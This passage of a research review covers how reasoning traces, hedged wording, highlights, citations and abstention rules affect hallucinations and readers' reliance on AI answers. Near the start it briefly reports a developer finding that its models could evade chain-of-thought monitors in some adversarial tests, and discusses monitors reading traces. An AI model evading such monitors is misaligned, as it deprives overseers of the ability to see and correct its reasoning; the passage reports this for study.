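Jia and Mu, who are concerned with automatic monitors that read a trace and intervene, draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the same numbers. On easy tasks the trace gives such a monitor little information, and on hard tasks the model may follow the wrong step through to an answer before the monitor can act. Someone deciding whether to believe an answer has more time, because they can still decide not to rely on it if they find an error after the model has finished writing.

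Most of the evidence on the newest models comes from their developers. In a safety assessment, OpenAI reports that its Astra models could evade the systems that monitor their traces in some adversarial tests, mainly when researchers told them to. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text and thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits Jia and Mu's pattern, since a model that needs its written steps to reach an answer has less freedom over what it writes. But the assessment is about catching unsafe behaviour, and a trace can be informative enough for that without reliably showing where a fact in the answer, such as a date, came from.

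### Faithful traces and true ones

Whether a trace is faithful is a separate question from whether it is correct. The table shows four invented traces in which the model is asked when the Eiffel Tower opened and gives the year of the World's Fair as its reason.

| Trace and answer | What produced the answer | Use to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| "The fair was in 1889, so 1889." | The date of the fair | Shows the true source of a right answer |
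| "The fair was in 1887, so 1887." | The same false belief about the fair | Shows where the error arose and what to look up |
| "The fair was in 1889, so 1889." | A year that the user had suggested | Hides the influence, but the reason is sound and easy to check |
| "The fair was in 1887, so 1887." | A year that the user had suggested | Hides the influence, but looking up the fair still exposes the error |

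Looking up the year of the fair settles the matter in all four cases, whether or not the trace is faithful. Faithfulness matters more when the reader can't check the reason and has to decide how far to trust it, or when a developer wants to know why the model went wrong. Young cites a similar argument by Baker and colleagues that traces can still be very informative for monitoring even if they don't match the computation exactly.

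A trace with no checkable content can't help a reader check the answer or see how it was made, but it can still make the model more accurate. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced the traces of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. On SimpleQA Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, accuracy was 20.6% with no trace and 26.2% with this filler. On EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions about people and things, it rose from 45.7% to 55.4%. The researchers conclude that a model can use the extra tokens for computation unrelated to their meaning.

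One test question asked when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Without a reasoning trace, the model answered 2019. With one, it gave the correct year, 2018, although the trace only restated the question and planned a web search the model could not run. The filler text also led to 2018, but a single "Let me think." did not. The original trace did not show where the year came from.

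Other traces help through their content. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model answered incorrectly without a trace. With one, it listed the kings in order and got the right name. The researchers then removed the statement that gave the answer, supplied the remaining facts as part of the question and turned the trace off. The model was right again, but when filler of the same length replaced the facts, it named the seventh king. Real traces also did better than filler across the full question sets.

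### False facts inside a trace

If a model uses facts in its trace to recall the answer, a false fact can lead it to a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues collected 100 traces for each of 2,000 questions and had Gemini 2.5 Flash check every stated fact with a web search. They compared traces in which all the facts were right with traces that contained at least one false fact, and excluded traces with facts that the search couldn't settle.

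| Questions | Right answers after only true facts | Right answers after at least one false fact |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% |
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% |

Part of this gap could arise because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. To check this, the researchers plotted each question's success rate after false facts against its rate after true ones. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, and the researchers take a slope below 1 to mean that false facts lower the success rate even on the same question. But some of the rates are based on as few as ten traces, and the random noise in such small samples also pulls a slope below 1. The effect of the false facts themselves may therefore be considerably smaller than the gap in the table.

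For a reader, the first column is as important as the gap. On SimpleQA Verified, almost 59% of the answers were wrong even when every fact checked in the trace was true, so someone who verified the whole trace and then accepted the answer would be misled more often than not. These are hard questions, chosen to test recall, and the checked facts did not include the answer itself, so the reader would still need to verify it separately.

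*Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) found that in nearly 70% of hallucination cases in reasoning, the text written so far led the model to state something false although it had the correct knowledge. This resembles the snowballing that Zhang and colleagues found in answers. Asking about the doubtful fact in a new session may therefore produce the correct answer. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* also notes that step-by-step reasoning can obscure the signs that many detectors rely on, so a trace may give readers more to inspect while making automatic detection harder.

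A model can also give a wrong answer after a correct trace. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) lists this as the second most common source of wrong answers, after an incorrect intermediate step. A reader can catch the mismatch by comparing the end of the trace with the answer, but only if the product shows enough of the trace.

The paper's title makes a broader claim, based on tests of twelve models on three benchmarks. In these tests, the models with extensive reasoning training hallucinated significantly more. Later reviews are more cautious. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds growing evidence for the claim but reports disagreement over models that have gone through a complete training process. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 58 sources on the question. None of the comparisons established,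 under matched conditions, that a specific change improved a model's reasoning while making it less reliable on facts.

Developers can use the facts in a trace even if readers never see them. Gekhman and colleagues simulated a system that generates several traces and answers only from those that contain at least one factual claim and no false ones. Accuracy rose from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. A live system would have to write several traces and look up the facts in each before showing the first word of the answer.

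## What readers do with reasons, sources and signs of doubt

Even a complete and honest explanation is of little use unless it helps readers rely on right answers and doubt wrong ones. Accepting a wrong answer is called over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is called under-reliance.

A warning that lowers trust can reduce over-reliance and increase under-reliance at the same time. Suppose a reader judges 100 answers, 80 of them right, and a product then adds the same warning to every answer. With invented numbers, the change might look like this:

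| | Reader accepts | Reader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 80 right answers | 72 before, 61 after | 8 before, 19 after (under-reliance) |
| 20 wrong answers | 16 before, 13 after (over-reliance) | 4 before, 7 after |

The reader now accepts 74 answers instead of 88, including three fewer wrong ones, but judges 68 answers correctly instead of 76. If the warning appeared mainly on wrong answers, the reader might also accept 74, 69 of them right and 5 wrong, and so judge 84 correctly. Because the same fall in trust can accompany better or worse judgement, researchers have to report results for right and wrong answers separately.

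### Putting doubt into words

The simplest sign of doubt is a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but the tower opened in 1887". *I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested such phrases on 404 people who answered yes/no medical questions, most of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. Participants who saw first-person doubt agreed with the system less often and gave more correct answers than those who saw no doubt. An exploratory analysis suggests they improved because they accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but…") had weaker effects in the same direction that were not statistically significant.

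The researchers attached the phrases to right and wrong answers at random, so the phrases did not indicate which answers were wrong. The phrases may have helped by making participants look at other information before deciding.

Small differences in wording can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) gives the share of readers who relied on an answer after different openings:

| Opening | Readers who relied on the answer |
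|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

The percentages rise in steps of four points, which suggests about 25 readers per phrase. With so few readers, the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could be chance, but the gap between the first row and the others is too large to be chance.

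If readers respond this strongly, the wording should match how likely the answer is to be right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how far ordinary answers fall short of this. They had 301 people each estimate, for 40 questions, the chance that a model's answer was right. When participants read the models' usual explanations, their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing. The models' own probabilities, which participants could not see, had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. The text therefore left out most of the information that the models' probabilities held about which answers were right.

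Longer explanations made participants more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC for telling them apart was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only a statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a system that chooses its wording from the model's confidence $p$:

$$\text{wording} = \begin{cases}\text{"not sure"} & p \le \theta_1\\ \text{"somewhat sure"} & \theta_1 < p \le \theta_2\\ \text{"sure"} & p > \theta_2\end{cases}$$

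With thresholds of 0.4 and 0.7, for instance, the 55% probability of "1887" would produce "I am somewhat sure that the tower opened in 1887". The researchers had shown participants each kind of wording at every level of confidence, so they simulated the system by keeping only the ratings where the wording matched the model's confidence. In those ratings, participants' estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Readers who saw the rule applied every time might respond differently.

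Wording that matches a model's confidence can be only as good as the signal used to measure that confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results and finds that such signals mostly reach an AUC of 0.70 to 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In one of its examples, a model that cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers would also withhold more than half of its correct answers. Hedging the doubtful answers does less damage because the reader still sees them, but a reader who ignored every hedged answer would lose just as many correct ones.

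### Marking the doubtful words

Highlighting the doubtful words in an answer shows readers which details are in doubt, unlike a hedge at the start. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) tested this with 30 programmers using an AI code-completion tool. They saw the code with no highlighting, with the least probable tokens highlighted, or with highlights on the tokens that a second model predicted a programmer would edit. Highlighting the predicted edits led to faster work and more targeted edits. Participants also asked for the reasons behind the highlights and for control over the threshold for highlighting.

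Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, got a less encouraging result with 192 people and eight hard medical questions. Four of the eight AI answers were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, another saw a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, and a third saw less probable words shaded in darker red. A fourth group saw no uncertainty information.

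Shaded words made participants agree with the AI more often. The other two displays did not, but they made participants less confident in their own answers. Those who saw the diagram also searched the web and opened links less often, apparently relying on the scores instead. None of the displays reliably improved accuracy, which the researchers think may be because the questions were difficult.

Agreement may have been higher because a wrong word stays unshaded if the model was confident about it, and readers may take the lack of shading as a sign that the word is safe. The shading used token probabilities, which also fall when a model could phrase the same thing in several ways. The programmers benefited from highlights that predicted where an edit was needed, and unlike someone reading a medical answer, they could run the code to see whether it worked. The three medical displays also differed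 in design and in how the system calculated the scores, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of finer detail.

### Reasons and links compared

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared two common additions to an answer, a paragraph of supporting reasons and a list of three links. Each of 308 participants answered eight hard factual questions, choosing between two possible answers after seeing the answer of a fictional model that was wrong half the time. The table gives the published rates at which participants agreed with the model. The last two columns use these rates to calculate the share of final answers that would be correct at two levels of model accuracy.

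| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct overall, model right 50% of the time | Correct overall, model right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Reasons | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Reasons and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Reasons made participants accept more answers, both right and wrong. Links made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, as an explanation should. Without either, participants accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.

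The best display depends on how accurate the model is. Links alone do best when half the answers are wrong, but adding reasons works better once the model is right more than about 57% of the time, because participants who see reasons reject fewer right answers. The last column assumes that readers would treat a more accurate model the same way, which they might not. It also shows how much accuracy readers can lose through under-reliance. Someone who accepted every answer from a model that is right 90% of the time would also be right 90% of the time, well ahead of all four groups. A display helps readers of a highly accurate model only if it makes them reject wrong answers without rejecting many right ones.

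Reasons can also expose an error. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. Participants accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. The contradictory and consistent explanations were for different questions, so the contradictions may not explain the whole gap.

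### Reasoning traces beside wrong answers

The reasons in that experiment were short paragraphs, whereas *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested full reasoning traces. Five groups of 25 school-leavers saw eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, hard enough that most could not solve them alone. Half of the AI answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly.

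| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full trace from DeepSeek-R1 | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

With the trace, participants accepted many more right answers than without it, and almost exactly as many wrong ones. These figures don't support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that traces make people accept answers whether or not they are right. Only the one-sided argument raised the acceptance of wrong answers, and only by four points. Each figure rests on about 100 judgements, so a difference of less than about 14 points could be chance, including the apparent benefit of showing both sides. Showing both sides is still promising, because it was the only format with which participants clearly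 accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

Readers were poor judges of how useful a trace was. When participants found the trace helpful, they accepted 87% of answers but judged only 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 36% but judged 67% correctly, because most of those answers were wrong. A confusing trace may therefore be a useful warning, which a smooth summary could remove. Among participants who thought they could solve a problem given more time, those with the summary judged 52% of answers correctly and those with the full trace 62%, though these subgroups are small.

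Making the reasoning easier to read may not help readers judge answers either. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), 80 people judged answers to mathematical word problems. Those who saw reasoning rewritten for readers found it more useful and easier to use, but they were no better at judging the answers and no more likely to correct them. The rewritten versions were much longer, which may have reduced the benefit.

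A reader who judges an answer by its reasoning trace has to notice when a step is wrong. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether 800 people could do this. They gave each person one AI explanation of a moral judgement about a picture and a short text, and asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They had planted errors in some of the explanations.

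| Explanation | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

Readers had a recall of 66% for invented details and a false alarm rate of 15.5%. The linear probe of Obeso and colleagues had a recall of 65% at a false alarm rate of 10%, on a very different task. Readers who aren't asked to look for errors would probably find fewer. The readers tested missed more errors when the explanation sounded confident, although the tone did not change how much they said they trusted the system.

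Missing steps were the hardest errors to notice, and Park and colleagues found they were also the most common errors in reasoning from six real models. This is a particular problem for summaries, which leave things out by design.

### How often readers check

Critics of explanation say that few people will check anything. In the experiment on reasons and links, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one every time they could. Participants opened links for about 26% of the answers that had them. The rate was 64% in a smaller study by the same researchers, in which 16 people talked through their decisions during the session. Being watched may make people more careful.

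Experienced users may check a model's reasoning more often. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) surveyed nine people who knew reasoning models well, and eight said they reviewed reasoning traces sometimes or often. According to the paper, ordinary users have no established way to do this, partly because the main products hide the intermediate steps.

Links seemed to help even some people who did not open them. When the model was wrong, participants answered correctly 19.5% of the time without links, 24.2% with links they did not open, and 37.0% when they opened one. By these figures, a little under half of the total improvement came from cases where nobody opened a link. People who open links may be more careful in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of opening one. Even among participants who opened a link, almost two thirds gave the wrong answer, although the linked pages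 were real, relevant and generally accurate.

### A source that exists and a source that supports the claim

Links are less dependable when the model chooses them itself. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested this over whole conversations in *HalluHard*. Their benchmark has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model asks a natural follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so the tested model writes three answers, with its earlier ones still in the prefix. The tested model has to cite a source for each factual claim, except in programming.

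An automatic judge then extracts claims from the answers, retrieves the cited pages in full, including PDFs, and checks for two kinds of error. A reference error means the source doesn't exist or its details are wrong, and a content error means the source doesn't support the claim. In one content error, a model cited the real SimpleQA paper for the claim that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge", but the paper stresses that the test's answers should not change over time.

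The table gives the share of claims with each error for the questions about research papers.

| Model | Reference errors | Content errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

Web search removed more than four fifths of Claude's reference errors but less than two thirds of its content errors. With search, about 23 of every 100 claims cited a real source that did not support them. A reader who checked only that the link led to a real paper with the right title would miss all of these. One reason for the remaining errors is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. A person could open them, so a link can be worth following even when the model did not read the page.

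Search did not help everywhere, and on legal questions GPT-5.2's overall hallucination rate rose slightly with it, from 33.5% to 35.6%. In the subjects that required citations, errors also snowballed across a conversation. They became more common in later answers, and 3% to 20% of the wrong references in a first answer appeared again later. A reader may mistake this repetition for confirmation.

The questions are deliberately hard, and the models date from 2025. Stronger models in the same family made fewer errors, so newer ones probably do better. The exact rates are also uncertain, because the judge agreed with human annotators on 88% of content decisions in a check of about 120 claims. But an unsupported citation can do particular harm, because several participants in the experiment on reasons and links wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible.

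### The effort of checking while the text arrives

Each format asks something different of a person who is reading as the model writes:

| Format | What the reader has to do | When the system can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged wording | Read a few extra words | Before the claim, so the system needs an early risk signal |
| Marked words | Notice the mark and decide how to respond | As soon as the word has a score |
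| Links | Open the page and find the passage | Once a search has found a source |
| Expandable trace | Open it and follow the reasoning | Before the answer, if the model writes the trace first |

Hedged wording takes readers the least effort and reasoning traces take the most. Hedging also works in a voice assistant. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) compared four formats and found that readers rated raw DeepSeek-R1 traces as more demanding and frustrating than summaries, explanations written afterwards or traces known to be correct. A long trace also draws attention away from the answer, which may already be on the screen.

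Participants in the 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues spent 2.1 minutes on a question when they opened a link and 1.1 minutes when they did not. A person can read about 240 words in that extra minute, so a reader who stops to check can fall well behind the text. Harder claims take longer to check. The two annotators who checked HalluHard's judge spent around 10 hours on their roughly 120 claims about research papers, or about five minutes per claim.

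A long answer contains too much to check at that pace. The answers that Prasad and colleagues studied contained about 65 names, dates and other entities each, so checking one answer at a minute per entity would take over an hour. Marks could show readers where to start. In the earlier example of an answer with 100 names and dates, the probe would flag 16 to check, including seven of the ten errors.

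Marking doubtful text works only if readers treat a mark as a reason to check. In the study by Villavicencio and colleagues, participants had links and a search tool, and one group also saw shaded words. The shading made them agree more but did not reliably make them more accurate. A more accurate signal might change that. The experiments also used short sessions and answers prepared in advance, so they don't show what people do while text is still arriving, or whether they start to ignore the marks after many false alarms.

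## Weighing the three strategies against each other

When a risk signal flags a doubtful date, a system can delete it, rewrite it or mark it for the reader. Supporters of the three strategies mostly accept the same measurements but disagree about whether the signal is good enough to act on without telling the reader, how much harm a false alarm does, how much delay is tolerable, and whether readers may see wrong text before the system fixes it.

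### What would settle the disagreements

Silent changes need the most accurate signal, because a reader who never sees the original text can't notice the system's mistakes. Obeso and colleagues do not consider their probes ready for real products. A decisive test would run a detector on live text from the product's own model, using questions from real users, and have people label the claims. It should report the share of flags that are correct as well as the AUC.

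The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system does next. Underlining a correct dose takes up a few seconds of the reader's time, while deleting it may leave a patient without the dose. The harm from a missed error varies just as widely. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) that a made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. An experiment could compare the strategies by deleting, rewriting or marking the same flagged claims for different users. It would have to measure what people decide and how long they take, because the reader studies found that people can like a format that doesn't help them.

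Probes add almost no delay, but outside checks can add a lot. Obeso and colleagues point out that one sentence may contain tens of claims, each of which needs several searches and calls to a model. A company could find out how much delay its users accept by varying the delay at random and recording how many leave and how many act on a wrong claim. The acceptable delay would probably differ between a question about a drug and one about a film.

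The last disagreement is about how long readers remember an error and how quickly they act on it. There is little reason to hold text back if readers forget a wrong date as soon as they see the correction, but prevention is worth some delay if they still remember the wrong date or have already put it in an email. Researchers could stream the same wrong date to several groups, correct it after one second for some and ten for others, and ask everyone for the date a day later. Comparing their answers with those of a control group that never saw the error would show how much harm the brief exposure did.

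### When to act on a doubtful claim

Part of the disagreement comes down to four numbers. Let $p$ be the probability that a claim is false and $M$ the cost of missing an error. Let $F$ be the cost of acting on a true claim (a cost here, not the false alarm rate), and $s$ the probability that acting on a false claim succeeds. Leaving the claim alone has an expected cost of $pM$. Acting costs $F$ if the claim is true, and $M$ if the claim is false and the repair fails. The system should therefore act if

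$$(1-p)F + p(1-s)M < pM$$

Subtracting $p(1-s)M$ from both sides leaves $(1-p)F < psM$, which gives the threshold:

$$p > \frac{F}{F+sM}$$

The table applies this to three actions, with an invented penalty of 10 for a missed error. Deletion always removes the claim, but deleting a true one carries a penalty of 5. Rewriting fixes half of the false claims but spoils a tenth of the true ones, so its average penalty for a true claim is a tenth of 10, or 1. A mark inconveniences the reader only slightly, but stops them believing a false claim only 30% of the time.

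| Action | $F$ | $s$ | Act if the claim is false with a probability above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 5 | 1 | 5 / (5 + 10) = 33% |
| Rewrite | 1 | 0.5 | 1 / (1 + 5) = 17% |
| Mark | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 / (0.5 + 3) = 14% |

Marking has the lowest threshold because a mistaken mark does little harm. A product can therefore mark claims that fall below the threshold for deletion, but only if readers respond to the marks. If a mark worked just 5% of the time, the threshold for marking would be 50%, which is higher than the one for deletion. If marks made readers trust false claims more, as the shaded words in one reader study may have done, marking would not be justified at any threshold.

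A system that can take all three actions should choose the one with the lowest expected loss for each claim. With these numbers, it would leave a claim alone if the probability that it is false is at most 14%, mark it up to 20%, rewrite it up to 44% and delete it above that. Deletion now starts at 44% instead of 33% because rewriting has a lower expected loss between those two probabilities.

The threshold for deletion depends only on the ratio between the harm of missing an error and the harm of deleting a correct claim. A missed error about a dose may do ten times as much harm as one about a film, but if wrongly deleting a correct dose also does ten times as much harm, the threshold stays at 33%. High stakes alone therefore don't justify deleting more. Snowballing lowers the threshold, because if a wrong date leads to a second false clause, $M$ doubles to 20 and the threshold falls to 20%.

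### A scoring rule that makes guessing unprofitable

Declining to answer a question is a decision similar to deleting a claim. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess partly because most tests reward it. A right answer earns a point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, so a guess can only help the score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining.

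They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ with every question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If an answer has a probability $q$ of being right, guessing pays only when

$$q - (1-q)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0 \quad\text{or, more simply,}\quad q > t$$

This is a special case of the threshold for acting on a claim. Abstaining always prevents the error, so $s$ is 1. It loses one point if the answer would have been right, so $F$ is 1, and $M$ is the penalty. The model should abstain if the probability of being wrong exceeds $1/(1+M)$, which equals $1-t$.

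At $t = 0.5$ the penalty is 1, as in the net score of AA-Omniscience. At 0.75 it is 3 (the preprint misprints this as 2), and at 0.9 it is 9. If the 55% that the model gave to "1887" were its true chance of being right, answering would earn an average of 0.10 points at a penalty of 1, but lose an average of 0.80 at a penalty of 3.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a short article about the preprint, compares two models on SimpleQA. The last three columns apply different penalties to the published results:

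| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |

The older o4-mini scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.04 points. With a penalty of 1 or 3 points, both models score worse than a model that declines every question, which would get zero.

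A test can apply such a penalty without stating it in the prompt. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) scores products that answer from supplied documents with a hidden penalty of 4 for each wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score only if the answer is more than 80% likely to be right. This measures how products behave as sold. Kalai and colleagues want the penalty stated in the prompt, because no single penalty suits every use and a model given the penalty can adapt to it.

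### Applying the threshold outside the model

The rule gives a model a reason to abstain, but it doesn't ensure that the model knows its chance of being right, as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested whether models follow a stated threshold. The main test put short factual questions to 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

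At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that instruction, abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points as the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9, when it should have increased. The models' behavior depended on the wording of the prompt rather than the threshold. The threshold also had almost no effect when Moon told the models the probability that their answer was correct. The frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did abstain more as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 they still scored worse than if they had abstained on every question.

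Training with a penalty doesn't fully solve this. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), a model trained with one fixed penalty learns a single balance between answering and abstaining, so a company would need another model for a product that needs a different balance. Moon trained one model on two stated thresholds, but the model did not consistently follow other thresholds.

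Moon's alternative applies the threshold in separate software. The model first answers, then judges in a new chat whether the answer is correct, and the software uses the probability of a "correct" verdict as a score. The software then recalibrates this score, converting it into a probability of being right based on how often answers with similar scores were right in the past.

| Threshold | Questions answered | Answers that were right |
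|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 46% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 17% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 4% | 89% |

The system now answers fewer questions as the threshold rises, and its accuracy is close to or above each threshold. Recalibration matters because raw confidence tends to be too high. *CalibraRL* (2026), a paper on answers based on retrieved documents, reports an average gap of about 32 percentage points between confidence and accuracy, with many wrong answers above 80% confidence. Raw scores this far off would make the formula for $p$ almost useless.

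But a recalibrated score can fail on new kinds of questions. When Moon recalibrated on ordinary trivia and tested on PopQA, which includes questions about obscure people and things, the system at a threshold of 0.75 did worse than if it had declined every question. In a related test on one model, 100 labelled questions were too few to beat that baseline, but 200 were enough. A company would therefore need labelled examples from its own users' questions, and would have to renew them when the model or the questions changed.

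### The same detector with two writers

As with the separate checkers, the comparison depends heavily on how often the model errs. If 200 of a model's 1,000 claims are false, a detector with 70% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate flags 140 false claims and 80 true ones. If a better model makes only 50 false claims in 1,000, the same detector flags 35 false claims and 95 true ones. The table shows the results of the three actions for both models, using the invented success rates from above.

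| | Weaker writer | Better writer |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before any action | 200 in 1,000 | 50 in 1,000 |
| Flags that are right | 64% | 27% |
| After deletion | 60 errors in 780 claims | 15 errors in 870 claims |
| After rewriting | 138 errors in 1,000 claims | 42 errors in 1,000 claims |
| After marking | 200 errors in 1,000 claims, 140 marked | 50 errors in 1,000 claims, 35 marked |

Deletion leaves the fewest errors in both columns, but rewriting and marking leave more text. For the weaker writer, deletion removes 80 true claims along with 140 false ones. Using the point values from the earlier table, that avoids 1,400 points of harm and causes 400. For the better writer, deletion removes almost three true claims for every false one. This does more harm than good, causing 475 points of harm and avoiding 350. Rewriting and marking still give this writer small net benefits, of 80 and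 about 58 points.

The same detector has become less useful because the model has improved. A stricter cut-off could make deletion worthwhile again. If it lowered false alarms to 2% and recall to 40%, the system would delete 20 false claims and 19 true ones, for a net benefit of 105 points. But it would leave 30 of the 50 errors in the text.

The illustration also assumes that the detector works equally well on both models. Obeso and colleagues found that their probes did worse on text from larger models. They suggest that a small detector model may lack the knowledge to recognize some correct facts in a larger model's answers. Developers should therefore retest their detector whenever they replace the writing model, and may have to switch from deleting claims to rewriting or marking them.

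### Why published reductions do not form a ranking

The rule for numbers in *LettucePrevent* removed up to 86% of unsupported numbers, the system in *Features as Rewards* reduced hallucinations by 58%, and steering in SingProbe-Med eliminated a quarter of wrong medical answers. The first percentage covers only digits in summaries, the second covers names and other details in long answers, and the third covers whole answers, so the highest percentage doesn't show which method is best. Streaming-VR was tested on other datasets, and the reader studies measured what people accepted rather than what a model wrote. Lamba and colleagues note that benchmarks often cover a single task, such as answering questions or summarizing. A method that does well on one task may not work on another.

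The choice of grader can also change a hallucination rate a good deal, even when the text stays the same. Moon had a language model and a simple program classify the replies of the same model. The language model counted 20% of them as abstentions, while the program, which looked for phrases such as "I abstain", counted 1%. The language model treated vague replies as abstentions, which the program couldn't do. In a check against labels based on two independent readings, the language model was right about 97% of replies and the program about 84%.

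Some scores also improve when a model says less. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on four leading models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. This reduced wrong answers for all four but also reduced right ones, so whether a paper reported a success or a failure would depend on whether it counted only hallucinations or only right answers.

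A fair comparison would give each method the same model, questions and grader, and let each keep the same amount of text. Moon's results show why the last condition matters. At a threshold of 0.5, the recalibrated system scored clearly better than the instruction to answer or abstain. When both answered the same number of questions, their accuracy did not clearly differ, so the recalibrated system seems to have scored better because it answered more questions, not because it chose them better.

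### Counting what an answer leaves in

For long answers, researchers often use F1@K, a measure that rewards true content as well as accuracy. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) credits it to Wei and colleagues, who also created the LongFact prompts. A checker splits the answer into single claims and counts $S$ supported and $N$ unsupported ones. The definitions in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *FactCorrector* (2026) amount to:

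$$P = \frac{S}{S+N} \qquad R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right) \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P+R_K}$$

$P$ is precision, the share of claims that are supported. $K$ is the number of supported claims that a reader would want, and $R_K$ is how close the answer comes to that number. Researchers call $R_K$ recall, but here recall measures the content of an answer rather than the share of errors that a detector flags. An answer with no supported claims scores zero.

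The next table applies the measure to one answer by the weaker writer, which contains 80 true and 20 false claims. The last row is a cautious answer with only ten claims, all true.

| Version | True | False | Precision | F1@60 | F1@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with or without marks | 80 | 20 | 80% | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Flagged claims deleted | 72 | 6 | 92% | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Flagged claims rewritten | about 86 | about 14 | 86% | 0.93 | 0.86 |
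| Ten safe claims | 10 | 0 | 100% | 0.29 | 0.18 |

The version with ten safe claims ranks first on precision alone but last on F1@K. The order of the other versions depends on $K$. Deletion scores best if 60 true claims are enough for the reader, and rewriting scores best if the reader wants 100. A developer could make either method look better by choosing $K$.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) criticizes a related measure for dividing by a "semi-arbitrary constant". It instead reports the number of supported claims and a rating of how helpful the answer is. The problem is smaller when a source defines what belongs in the answer. For example, *Precise Information Control* gives the model a list of claims to include and sets $K$ to the length of that list.

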